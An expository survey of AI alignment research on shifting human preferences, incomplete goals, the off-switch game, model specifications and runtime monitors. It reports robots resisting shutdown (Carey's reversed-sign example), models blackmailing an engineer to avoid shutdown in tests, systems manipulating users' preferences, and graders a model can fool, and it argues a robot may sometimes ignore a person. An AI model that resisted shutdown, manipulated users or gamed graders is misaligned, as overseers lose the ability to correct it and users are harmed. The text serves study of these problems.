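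Evidence about longer periods comes from psychology, economics and sociology. Kanwal and Tran (2026) draw on these fields in *Constructive Alignment* to argue that most alignment research wrongly treats preferences as fixed. They distinguish four layers of preference: immediate wants, practical goals, commitments that form part of a person's identity, and abstract values such as security and benevolence. Hunger can change a want within hours. Surveys across many countries also find that values differ between generations. Asking about a preference can itself alter it. For example, people like a medical treatment better when a doctor describes it by its survival rate instead of its death rate. Some alignment researchers already avoid assuming that values are fixed. After reviewing 172 papers, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*,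 defined alignment as an ongoing process between people and machines.

### When a system can change its user

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the state of the world changes but the reward function stays the same. Carroll and colleagues let the reward function change too. They write θ for everything in a person's mind that affects how they judge events, including preferences, beliefs and moods. If the world is in state s, the person is in state θ and the system takes action a, the probability of each possible next state is

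T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a).

The person then judges what happened by their own reward function, R_θ(s, a, s′). Because θ′ depends on a, the system's action can change how the person will judge its next action.

Their main example is Bob, whose AI system chooses each day whether to leave him alone or show him conspiracy theories. At first, Bob gives 10 points to a day when the system leaves him alone and −100 to a day when it shows him conspiracy theories. Seeing them turns him into a believer by the next day. As a believer, he gives −100 points to a day without them and 100 to a day with them. If the system stops showing them, he stops believing them and goes back to his original scores.

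The table compares two plans over ten days. The total depends on whose judgement counts.

| Who judges each day | Leave Bob alone | Show him conspiracy theories every day |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is on that day | 100 | 800 |
| Bob as he was at the start | 100 | −1,000 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 100 | 1,000 |
| The average of original Bob and believing Bob | −450 | 0 |

If Bob judges each day by what he wants that day, changing his preferences scores 800 points and serving his existing ones scores 100. Changing them loses 100 points on the first day but earns 100 on each of the other nine. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommendation services trained to maximise clicks over time use roughly this standard, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Judging by Bob's final preferences also favours changing him, while judging by his initial preferences favours leaving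 him alone.

Averaging the two Bobs' scores, which looks like a fair compromise, favours the conspiracy theories here because the believer feels more strongly. If we halve all the believer's points, the totals become −200 for leaving Bob alone and −250 for changing him, and the answer reverses. Nobody knows how to check whether one point means the same to both Bobs.

Another possibility is to allow only plans that neither Bob considers worse than inaction. This protects the original Bob, but in this example inaction is the only plan that passes. Kanwal and Tran object that the test would often rule out everything except inaction in real situations too.

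The earlier preference isn't always the right one to follow either. If Bob had started as a believer, the system would have to pull him back into his old beliefs whenever he began to recover. Carroll and colleagues also adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. When his AI assistant encourages him to become one, he finds that he hates it. An assistant that followed his original ambition would keep him writing poetry even though it made him miserable.

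A shorter planning horizon would help Bob, since over two days leaving him alone still scores 20 points and the alternative scores 0. But it would make other harms more likely. Clickbait gets more clicks today but reduces users' trust in the service later, so a system that plans only one step ahead will choose it.

Carroll and colleagues then give another example with the same numbers. Diana is tired and lying on the couch, and her AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge, but once she has exercised she is glad of it and wants more. Many people would approve of changing Diana and disapprove of changing Bob, but a formula that uses only the numbers has to treat the two cases the same way. A critic could object that the model leaves out something important, such as whether the system deceived the person, and Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument depends partly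 on such gaps. But filling this gap would require someone to decide which kinds of influence are legitimate.

All eight standards in the comparison either give the system a reason to influence people in ways they may not want or make it too cautious to be useful. The comparison uses toy examples, which show that each standard can fail but not how often it would fail in practice.

### Moving norms and moving targets

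Some experimental evidence suggests that AI systems can change people's opinions. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites an experiment in which people who wrote with an opinionated language model shifted their views on policy. In another, short conversations with an AI system reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20 percent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Many people would welcome that second change. Both experiments measured opinions on particular questions, so they don't show that AI systems change people's basic values.

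Tomašev and colleagues are more concerned that a personal assistant may keep people's values from changing. In their mathematical model, V stands for a person's values, M for the assistant's picture of those values, and E for the values that work best in the society of the time. People learn from society, while the assistant pulls them towards its picture of who they used to be:

dV/dt = w(E − V) + α(M − V)

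dM/dt = λ(V − M)

Here w is how fast people learn from society, α is how strongly the assistant influences them, and λ is how fast it updates its picture. If E moves at a steady speed v, a person's values eventually trail behind it by

(v/w) × (1 + α/λ).

Without an assistant, α is zero and the lag is v/w. With the default settings of α = λ = 0.1, the assistant doubles the lag. If it updated its picture five times as fast, the lag would be only 20 percent longer than without an assistant. In a simulation of a sudden, extreme change in norms, people with a weakly influential assistant soon adapted, but those with a strongly influential one remained stuck. They also kept using the assistant, because it still agreed with them.

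The result follows fairly directly from the model's assumptions, because the assistant can only pull people towards their own past, so more influence must mean more lag. Lag is harmful only if E is worth following. If a society is moving towards persecuting a minority, someone who lags behind behaves better than their neighbours. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resisting social change is sometimes a moral necessity, but in their equations every departure from E is a loss.

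A safety guarantee can still hold when norms relax, but it may not hold when they become stricter. The same norm can also change in both directions at once. Suppose a hotel in the 1950s had programmed a booking machine never to give a room to an unmarried couple. Most people have since dropped that rule, and many would now count turning the couple away as a failure.

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, uses the term "performative target shift" for cases in which the AI system itself changes the target. For example, people who deal with AI systems every day may become more willing to let them act on their own. Großmann offers this as a possibility and doesn't measure it.

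The same thing could happen to a failure set. Suppose the company that owns the delivery robots uses complaints to decide whether the robots may keep passing people at half a metre. After a year, complaints have fallen by 90 percent, so the company concludes that half a metre is acceptable. People may have stopped minding, but they may also have given up complaining or started crossing the road to avoid the robots. Only the first is a change in what people count as a failure, and the company can't tell from the complaints which one happened.

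### The specification trap

In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) argues more generally, from three premises, that no fixed statement of values is enough to keep AI systems aligned as they become more capable and independent.

**Facts about choices don't settle what is right.** The philosopher David Hume observed that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from facts alone. When a person prefers one answer to another, the choice may express a deep conviction, a whim or a misunderstanding, and the record looks the same in each case. The kidney study illustrates this. But the problem mainly affects specifications that a system learns from data. People can decide on a rule such as "the car must not hit anyone" without deriving it from records of drivers' choices.

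Spizzirri answers a similar objection by arguing that assuming a moral framework only moves the gap, since the assumption itself needs a justification. That argument applies equally to rules that people revise every year, so it gives no particular reason to avoid fixed rules. Spizzirri also considers moral realism, the view that there are objective moral facts. Even if there are such facts, people would still need a way to tell whether their specification had captured them.

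**Values are plural.** Spizzirri follows Isaiah Berlin, who argued that some values have no common measure. A content moderator, for example, has to balance free expression against users' safety, and on Berlin's view there is no correct amount of safety that makes up for a given loss of expression. A reward function has to assume an amount, because it gives every outcome a single number. Designers could keep a separate score for each value and discard only the options that some alternative beats on every score. Spizzirri objects that the system must still choose among the remaining options when it acts. A higher-level rule for settling conflicts doesn't solve this either, because people disagree about that rule too.

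This is less of a problem for a failure set, which doesn't have to rank everything. Pluralism is also a problem for specifications that people keep revising. Spizzirri concedes that a system with such a specification would still have to choose.

**A fixed statement of goals will fit poorly in situations that the system creates.** Suppose an assistant must get its user's consent before doing anything important. At first, this means the user has to say yes. After years of daily use, the user trusts the assistant enough to approve things they would once have refused. The assistant has cultivated this trust because trusting users are easier to help. Spizzirri argues that the original rule can't distinguish free consent from manipulated consent of this kind, because the distinction didn't exist when people wrote the rule. Ordinary concepts also have open texture, meaning that they leave some cases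 unsettled, but here the system itself produces those cases.

The example is plausible, but the distinction is much older than AI. Courts have long set aside gifts and contracts obtained through undue influence. The consent rule could have included that distinction, so its absence looks like an ordinary omission and is weaker evidence that no fixed text could cover what happens next.

Revising the specification regularly is the obvious remedy, though Spizzirri argues that retraining only replaces one frozen snapshot with a newer one. The model by Tomašev and colleagues suggests that newer snapshots can still help a great deal. If E moves at a steady speed v, the gap between a person's values and the assistant's picture of them settles at v/λ, where λ is the speed of updating, so doubling λ halves the gap. But the model fixes in advance the dimensions along which values can vary. Spizzirri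 expects new dimensions to appear, and faster updating can't add one that nobody has thought of.

Spizzirri also argues that the usual remedies undermine each other. For example, collecting more data about people's choices also records more conflicts between their values. Spizzirri accepts that this doesn't prove every fixed specification must fail.

On this account, problems start with "closure", when a specification stops updating from the process it governs. A system is closed if neither its objective nor the concepts it uses to interpret values can change during operation, even if its other parameters can. Spizzirri accepts that a closed specification is often adequate for a bounded tool under outside supervision, which would include the braking car. More autonomous systems would need values that can still be revised through continuing contact with people.

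This proposal has the same problem as Bob's system. If a system's actions can change people's values, and its objective is then revised to match, the system may score better by changing people than by serving them. Spizzirri acknowledges that an open specification could be manipulated, and that checking one is at least as hard as checking a closed one. The hope is that people could watch a system's values develop and intervene, as they do with children. But parents and psychologists know a lot about how children usually develop, and nobody has comparable experience with AI systems of this kind.

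Spizzirri also cites tests in which AI models misbehaved much more when they had tools and greater independence. These tests only weakly support the argument, because a model can misbehave by ignoring a specification that is still adequate.

### Reasons to keep a standard fixed

Some prohibitions have lasted almost 4,000 years. The Code of Hammurabi punished theft, and it punished builders whose houses collapsed and killed someone. A collapsing house is still a failure state. But under the Code, if the house killed the owner's slave, the builder only had to supply another slave. People's views about whose death matters, and how much, have changed since then. A specification may therefore still seem right as written, even though people now understand its words to cover different things.

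Kanwal and Tran report that abstract values are relatively persistent, and that people in different cultures organise them around a small set of shared dimensions. An engineer could make a specification last longer by writing it in terms of these values, but it would then leave more to interpretation. For example, "protect people's security" is a much less specific instruction for a robot than "stay a metre away from people".

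Predictability is another reason for a fixed standard. Großmann points out that negligence law judges an action by what people could have known at the time, and argues that alignment also needs a target fixed in advance. Otherwise, after any bad outcome, people could call the system misaligned by deciding that they had never intended that outcome. Engineers also need a fixed text for a proof, because they can't prove that a system will satisfy a rule people haven't yet written.

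People sometimes want a fixed rule because they expect their preferences to change. Alice told her assistant to refuse later requests because she knew she would be tempted. If an assistant always followed the latest preference, nobody could use it to keep a resolution. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot directly express such preferences about future preferences.

Perhaps the strongest reason not to let a safety target follow public opinion is that anyone who can change opinion can then change the target, including a company, a government or the AI system itself. Suppose a rule against deceiving users lapses once most of them say they don't mind. A system could then escape the rule by persuading them not to mind. A fixed rule would still count the deception as a failure, but it would also preserve the mistakes of the people who wrote it.

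Kanwal and Tran look for a middle way that would let a system influence people within limits, which include not manipulating them or distorting their beliefs. They also want people to endorse the result when they look back. Endorsement isn't enough by itself, because Bob the believer would endorse what the system did to him. The other limits have to protect him, and someone must decide how strict those limits should be.

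Großmann discusses Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling's proposal to align AI with principles that come from a fair process, rather than with a fixed set of values. Großmann considers this more plausible than assuming a single correct set of values, but objects that people would have to agree on what makes a process fair. They would also have to decide how to deal with AI systems' influence on the people taking part. Even if the systems had no vote, they would still have influenced the opinions that people formed with their help.

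## Building a system to cope with an incomplete goal

A worker paid for each box they move will still walk around a vase in their path, because they treat the contract as an incomplete guide to what the employer wants. Several researchers have tried to build the same habit into machines. Their designs can cope with some omissions in the goal, but each depends on an assumption that someone has to get right in advance.

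### The reward function as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical engineer who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She has only lawns and paths in mind. The robot later comes across lava, which her reward function doesn't penalise, and it may drive straight in if it follows the function literally.

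Their alternative is for the robot to work out which true reward functions would have led a reasonably competent designer to write this one. They assume that a designer is more likely to write a proxy if it leads to good behaviour in the situations she had in mind:

P(proxy | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

V is the true reward the robot would earn on average in the designer's training environment if it followed a given proxy. β measures how good the designer is at choosing a proxy. At β = 0 she chooses at random, so her choice gives no evidence about the true reward. The robot then uses Bayes' theorem to infer the true reward from the proxy she chose.

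Suppose the training map has a dirt path of 8 cells and a shortcut across 4 cells of grass. A dirt cell costs 1, and the robot thinks it equally likely that a grass cell costs 1 or 3. The designer can choose between a proxy that sends the robot along the path and one that sends it over the grass, and she chooses the path. If grass costs 3, the path costs 8 and the shortcut 12, so with β = 0.5 she would choose the path with probability

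e⁻⁴ / (e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁶) = 88 percent.

If the penalty for grass is 1, the shortcut's total penalty is only 4, and the probability that she would choose as she did is 12 percent. After seeing her choice, the robot therefore assigns a probability of 88 percent to the penalty for grass being 3.

Her choice doesn't change the robot's beliefs about lava. Neither route crosses any, so V is the same whether the penalty for a lava cell is 0 or 50. Even if the proxy explicitly gives lava a weight of zero, the robot shouldn't rely on that weight, because any other weight would have led to the same behaviour in training.

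### Lava and gold

Uncertainty about the value of lava isn't enough to keep the robot out of it. Suppose each dirt cell is worth −1, and a lava cell is equally likely to be worth −20, 0 or +20. The robot can reach its target by crossing 4 cells of dirt and 2 of lava, or by going around over 10 cells of dirt. Lava is worth 0 on average, so the short route has an average score of −4 and the long one scores −10. A robot that maximises its average score will therefore take the short route, just as the literal robot would.

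Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot plan for the worst of the reward functions it considered plausible. The short route then scores −4 − 40 = −44, so the robot goes around.

This kind of caution needs a reference point. Changing what counts as zero can change which plan looks best in the worst case, even though adding a constant to every score doesn't change which plan has the best average. The researchers compared several reference points and found that what the robot would typically have encountered in training worked best. They expect the right choice to vary with the situation. The formal definition of harm has a similar difficulty, since somebody has to choose its default utility.

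In simulations, the robot trained on maps of dirt and grass and was then tested on maps that were 5 percent lava. It avoided the lava reliably when its sensors labelled each kind of terrain. In a harder version, it had only 50 raw measurements of each cell and no label for lava. It did nearly as well if the designer's reward function used those measurements directly. But if a classifier first had to label every cell as dirt, grass or target, all the methods did much worse, because the classifier could label lava as "target" before the robot began to plan. As with the robotaxi's table of collisions, careful reasoning about the existing categories couldn't make up for the missing one.

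The method has other limits, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge. A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid a pot of gold as well as lava. The method also assumes that the designer's mistakes are random and independent, but Booth and colleagues found that most of their participants made the same mistake, ranking states without considering how rewards add up. A robot built on this assumption would probably take a shared misconception for a real preference.

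More evidence from the designer would help with both problems. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect follow-up questions to be important. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate reward function for each of several environments, and the robot combines them into one estimate. If one of those environments contains lava, the reward function she writes for it is evidence about how the robot should treat lava, but somebody still has to think of including lava.

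### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a robot has reason to ask the simplest question it can, whether it may go ahead. The paper's model is a small example of an assistance game, in which a robot tries to get a person what they want without knowing exactly what that is.

The robot is considering an action worth u to the person. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the robot off, which is worth 0. A rational person allows the action only when u isn't negative, so the three choices are worth

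- acting: E[u]
- switching off: 0
- deferring: E[max(u, 0)]

where E means the average over the robot's beliefs. The quantity max(u, 0) is never less than u and never less than 0, so its average can't be less than either alternative.

For example, suppose u is +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and switching off has a value of 0. Deferring has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the person stops the action whenever it would do harm. The robot defers because the person has information about u that it lacks, not because it was built to obey.

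The advantage shrinks as the robot grows more confident, and it can disappear if the person makes mistakes. In the last column of the table, the person makes the wrong decision 10 percent of the time.

| Robot's confidence that u = +10 | Act | Defer to someone who never errs | Defer to someone who errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 4.6 |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 7.9 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 8.9 |
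| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

When the robot is 99 percent confident, it does better by ignoring a person who errs this often. A robot should sometimes ignore a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

Their own model of human error is kinder, since people in it err mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about u follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring is

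σ² × r − |μ| × c.

Here r measures how closely the person's decision follows the true value of u, and c is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The robot's uncertainty and the person's good judgement both favour deferring to the person.

Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as doubtful as possible, because an excessively uncertain robot is less useful, especially when it has more actions to choose from. The model also assumes that waiting has no downside, which is untrue for a car 40 metres from a traffic jam, and that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. If the robot had another source, it might have reason to disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

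### When the robot becomes certain, or starts out wrong

A robot that learns from people's decisions gradually loses its reason to ask for them. The person who errs 10 percent of the time approves a good action nine times as often as a bad one, so each approval multiplies the odds that the action is good by 9. A robot that starts at 60 percent confidence reaches 93 percent after one approval and 99 percent after two. With these payoffs, acting is better than deferring once confidence exceeds about 95 percent, so the robot stops asking after the second approval. This is efficient if the action is good and stays good. But the person may later change their mind, which raises the question of whose preferences count over time, and by then the robot is no longer asking.

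A worse problem arises when the robot's prior, its beliefs before it sees any evidence, excludes the true goal. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by a number that depends on the evidence, so a hypothesis that starts at zero stays at zero. For example, the designers of a cleaning robot might let it consider many possible views about dust and speed, but none in which noise matters. If it vacuums at 2 a.m. and the owner switches it off every night, the robot can only conclude that the owner is switching it off by mistake, or perhaps prefers dusty carpets. The omission has moved from the goal to the prior, where it may be harder to find because a list of hypotheses about human wishes is longer and less familiar than a list of instructions.

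In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) works through a case in which the error is a single wrong sign. (CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a formal version of the assistance game.) One action is worth either 2 or −50 to the person, with equal probability, and a safe alternative is worth 1. In 10 percent of cases, the programmers have reversed a sign in the robot's reward function, so the robot assigns +54 to the −50 outcome. This robot takes the dangerous action whatever the person tells it, and it ignores an order to shut down. The −50 outcome therefore happens 5 percent of the time, which lowers the average by 2.5. Even if every other case were worth 2, the average would be −0.6, so the person would do better not to use the robot.

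Adding a shutdown command helps because the person can order the safe alternative and shut the robot down if it disobeys, which is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. But a faulty robot may avoid the places where the command works. If the designers offer a large reward for shutting down, a robot without the fault will shut down too and do nothing useful. They could instead give the robot exactly the reward it would have earned by continuing. In Carey's example, this works if avoiding the shutdown command slightly reduces the robot's reward, but fails if avoiding it increases the reward even slightly.

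Other researchers had proposed first testing how well the robot's model predicts the person's instructions. Carey shows that this test can fail too. If the robot can't tell a good action from a bad one and gives both the same name, it will predict the instructions perfectly and then carry out the bad action every time.

Designers can also make mistakes outside the reward function. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) examines systems that infer a reward from people's behaviour. To guarantee that the inferred reward leads to exactly the right choices, such a system generally needs a correct model of how the world responds to actions and of how much people discount the future. Small errors in these will presumably cause only small errors in behaviour, so they are less alarming than a reversed sign in the reward.

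Carey recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, and that works even if the rest of the system is badly wrong. The system must also have no incentive to remove it. Carey considers this feasible but doesn't provide a design. Engineers would again rely on a written failure state, "still running after a shutdown command", but only for one small part of the machine. A formal proof makes sense there because the condition is short and a sensor can check it.

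### Updating the goal or limiting side effects

The designs so far try to infer what the goal leaves out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that full optimisation drives omitted attributes to their minimum, but also that people can recover value in two ways without writing a complete goal.

One way to cope with an incomplete goal is to hold the attributes it omits fixed. If the recommendation service has to leave diversity and well-being at their starting value of 6, it ends with a utility of 19.5, compared with 14.1 when it optimises without restriction. As long as the proxy gives the attributes it includes the same value that people do, every gain in the proxy is a real gain.

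It is hard for the robot to hold constant things that nobody has listed. Researchers have tried limiting how much a system changes the world overall, which doesn't require a list. But a general limit doesn't distinguish the side effects people mind from the ones they don't. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect the idea to remain hard to implement robustly.

The other way is to keep changing the proxy. At regular intervals, people look at the state of the world and give the robot a new proxy made up of the attributes that currently offer the most utility per unit of the shared resource. In the recommendation service, this ratio is 1/(2s) for an attribute with value s. At the start it is 0.25 for revenue and engagement, which are both 2, but only 0.08 for diversity and well-being, so the designers are right to begin with revenue and engagement. As those rise, their ratios fall. If the service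 reaches 5 on all four attributes, every ratio is 0.1 and the designers should switch it off. The method guarantees only improvement, so a less balanced path could end slightly below the best state.

For this to work,

- the robot mustn't waste resources, so that any fall in an omitted attribute at least pays for a gain in the proxy;
- it must change the world slowly enough for people to respond;
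- it mustn't stop people from changing its goal or switching it off; and
- people must be able to see every attribute and know how much they value it.

Without the first condition, the robot could destroy a great deal of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue, and switching it off immediately is the only plan that is safe in the worst case. Combining both remedies works even better in the model. If people repeatedly let the robot trade the most valuable attribute against the least valuable while keeping the others unchanged, it eventually reaches the best possible state.

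The last condition on the list limits how far this result applies. The people in the model know everything they care about but can't put it all into one proxy. Updating therefore solves the problem of goals that would take too much work to write out in full, but it doesn't help with an attribute that everybody has forgotten, or one that declines so slowly that nobody notices.

### Principles in place of rules

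A language model is trained on a great deal of text about what people want, so its developers can leave more to interpretation than the designer of the Lavaland robot could. Anthropic and OpenAI publish long documents describing how their models should behave, and both have been moving from detailed rules towards general principles.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its model Claude. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles*, describes it as a move away from a simple list of rules. The document runs to about 20,000 words, and Anthropic uses it in both supervised training and reinforcement learning, according to Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026), in *Scaling Laws*. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves many questions open. They expect parts of it to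 look wrong in retrospect and plan to revise it.

OpenAI published the current version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values so that they can use good judgement where their instructions are silent. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the Spec's five core values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. A chain of command settles which instructions apply when they conflict, and a new part covers how conversations and memories should inform a model's view of what someone wants. This is close to inverse reward design, in that the model treats an instruction as evidence of what someone wants and uses the context to judge how far the instruction applies.

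OpenAI's revised Model Spec, though, makes deference an explicit principle rather than leaving it to the model's own uncertainty. The model should cooperate when people monitor, correct or shut it down, as 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026) reports. A robot in the off-switch game defers only while it expects to gain from deferring, but a model that had fully absorbed this new principle would accept shutdown even when it was sure it was right. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) also explains that models should not pursue benefiting humanity as a goal on their own initiative, which rules out one very open-ended form of optimisation.

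OpenAI calls the Spec a "living document" and revised it twice within about ten weeks in 2026. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record that the August revision removed guidance written for older models that didn't reason before answering. Changes in the models had made that guidance outdated, which is a form of specification drift. The models can also lag behind the specification. 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026) reports OpenAI's admission that its current models don't yet fully reflect the October text.

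The move to principles may be smaller than it looks. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. The main criticism was that in many of the new examples, several considerations already support the same answer, so the examples don't help a model or a reader decide a difficult case. Examples are most useful where the principles conflict.

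### Searching the principles for contradictions

A document with many principles can contain two that conflict, and nobody may notice until a user's request involves both. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, searched for such conflicts systematically. They started with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had AI models write requests in which the two values in each pair conflict. In one request, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will save 50 percent on IT costs.

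Twelve models from four companies answered the requests. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value, and the researchers measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the scores. Their threshold was 1.5, which is the standard deviation when six answers score 6 and the other six score 3. More than 70,000 of some 300,000 requests produced substantial disagreement among most of the models.

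Five OpenAI models trained to follow the same Spec provide a better test than models from different companies, since companies may want different things. Three AI judges checked the models' answers against the 2025 version of the Spec. All five answers violated it in 0.7 percent of cases where the models largely agreed, and in 9.7 percent of cases where they disagreed most. If five quite different answers all break the rules, there may be no answer that follows them. When Zhang and colleagues read such cases, they found principles that directly contradicted each other.

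In other cases, very different answers all passed. The Spec had a gap there and allowed almost anything. *Mind the Gap* (2026) points out that gaps, like contradictions, leave a lot of discretion to the people who rate a model's answers and to the training algorithm.

The percentages are less reliable than the overall pattern. The judges agreed only about 70 percent of the time, and they often disagreed because they read the same principle differently. If an objection from any one judge counts as a violation, the 9.7 percent becomes 49.4 percent. All five models could also share a fault that comes from their training, not from the Spec. The researchers generated the requests to cause conflict, so the rates don't apply to ordinary conversations. OpenAI has rewritten the Spec since then, and these results don't show whether the new version has fewer contradictions.

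### Training with reasons

Good principles are useful only if a model applies them in situations its training didn't cover. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to achieve this. In earlier tests that put models into fictional dilemmas, some models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training Claude on similar dilemmas with good answers improved its test score but not its behaviour in separate audits that didn't resemble the training.

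Explaining the good answers worked better. Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What* gives the figures for one test, in which the model originally resorted to blackmail 22 percent of the time:

| Training | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| None of this kind | 22% |
| Good answers without the ethical reasoning | 15% |
| The same answers with the reasoning | 3% |

Answers that include reasoning are longer, so part of the gain could come from the extra text. That seems less likely given the results from a different training set, in which the model advised users who faced ethical dilemmas. Three million tokens (word fragments) of this advice helped as much as 85 million tokens of examples that imitated the test, even though giving advice is quite unlike being in the dilemma.

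Training on material unrelated to the test also reduced misbehaviour, by a factor of 3.4, according to the blogger ice-ice-bear (2026). Anthropic then checked whether later reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to please its grader, would erase the gains. It applied reinforcement learning to several small models that had started from different data, and those that began better aligned remained better aligned throughout. But Anthropic chose training tasks aimed at harmlessness, so the check doesn't show that the gains would survive long training on, say, coding tasks with a grader that a model can fool.

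Training a model on cases like those in a test also makes the test less informative, as *AI Safety at the Frontier* notes. A model trained on blackmail dilemmas may pass the test because it recognises them, and its developers then lose a way of finding out how it behaves in situations it doesn't recognise.

Kutasov and colleagues found that some methods generalise better than others on the tests Anthropic ran, but even the best could fail in situations unlike those tests.

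What a model learns from training on principles has the same role as the prior in the off-switch game. It determines which readings of an instruction the model considers and how readily the model accepts correction. Carey could point to the wrong sign in a reward function because a programmer had written it down. Developers have no such written record of what a language model learns from its constitution, so they have to infer it from the model's behaviour and from partial measurements of its internal activity.

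## Checking and revising a specification during use

Developers can't know before release exactly what a model has learned from its principles, so they have to keep checking it afterward. Engineers do the same even with machines they understand well. They treat the specification and its domain assumptions as provisional, look for signs that either has failed, and decide beforehand how the machine will respond.

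### A simple controller in reserve

The usual method is runtime assurance, which has four steps:

1. Engineers write down each assumption behind the guarantee.
2. For each assumption, they choose something to measure and a limit beyond which they will treat the assumption as broken.
3. They build a fallback, a controller that is simple enough to verify and can bring the system to a safe state.
4. During operation, a runtime monitor compares the measurements with the limits and switches to the fallback while there is still time for it to work.

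Lui Sha and colleagues developed a well-known version, the simplex architecture, in the 1990s. Like the braking car's safety filter, it lets a complicated controller run the system until the system is about to leave the states from which a simple controller could keep it safe, then switches to the simple controller. Engineers have to verify the simple controller and the switch, but not the complicated controller. The architecture suits AI because nobody knows how to verify a large neural network.

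Suppose a neural network drives the braking car, the fallback can only brake at 5 m/s², and the monitor checks the car every tenth of a second. At 20 m/s, the monitor has to allow for the worst thing the network could do before the next check, such as accelerating at 3 m/s². The car would then travel 2 metres, reach 20.3 m/s, and need another 41.2 metres to stop. The monitor must therefore start braking when the gap falls to 43.2 metres. If it checked only once a second, it would have to start at 74.4 metres.

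In a variant called black-box simplex, the computer checks at each step that the fallback could still reach safety after the complicated controller's next action, instead of working out the whole unsafe set in advance. Each check therefore covers only the next step or two.

The fallback also depends on assumptions. If the brakes have worn and can slow the car at only 4 m/s², a monitor that switches at 43.2 metres will let the car hit the traffic at 7.4 m/s. Switching controllers doesn't help, because both use the same brakes. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore recommend that a driverless car's fallback satisfy a smaller set of safety rules under weaker assumptions about its surroundings. A fallback designed for brakes of only 3 m/s² would still work with the worn brakes, but at this speed the car would have to stay at least 67 metres from the traffic. They also point out that disabling the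 main controller without a replacement can be dangerous, because a moving car needs something to steer it to a stop. Even a fallback that works as designed can cause harm, as when the Cruise taxi pulled over with a pedestrian underneath.

### What a monitor can detect

A monitor is most reliable when it checks a written assumption that a sensor can measure. Even then, normal use may not produce the evidence it needs. A week of gentle braking doesn't show that a car can still brake at 5 m/s², so its engineers would have to schedule a hard stop, perhaps at the depot each morning.

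Some monitors can also detect problems that nobody listed. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest comparing actual events with the world model's predictions. If the car slows less than predicted, the monitor can respond without knowing whether the cause is ice, worn brakes or an overloaded boot. But this works only if the unexpected cause changes something the car measures. The monitor would miss a child hidden behind a parked van, because the child changes neither the car's speed nor its distance from the traffic.

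These monitors also check only domain assumptions, not what people want. On the road that became a shared street, a car that passes close to pedestrians at speed will match every prediction, so the monitor will not flag it. The problem will go unnoticed unless somebody asks the pedestrians or they complain.

A monitor also needs accurate information about the world. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, describe an AI-controlled drone that is safe as long as it stays in a particular block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can check its position, and a conventional guidance system can bring it back. A self-driving car is harder to guard because the monitor has to know where other people are, which usually requires machine learning.

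A monitor can miss a failure if it relies on the same software as the system it checks. In 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, so it never correctly predicted her path. A monitor that relied on that software would have checked the car's plans against the same wrong predictions.

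Engineers could use a simpler monitor, such as automatic emergency braking. Bloomfield and Rushby cite American Automobile Association tests in which current systems were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but useless against sideways collisions at junctions. A sensitive emergency brake also affects normal driving, because the main controller has to avoid safe manoeuvres that would trigger it.

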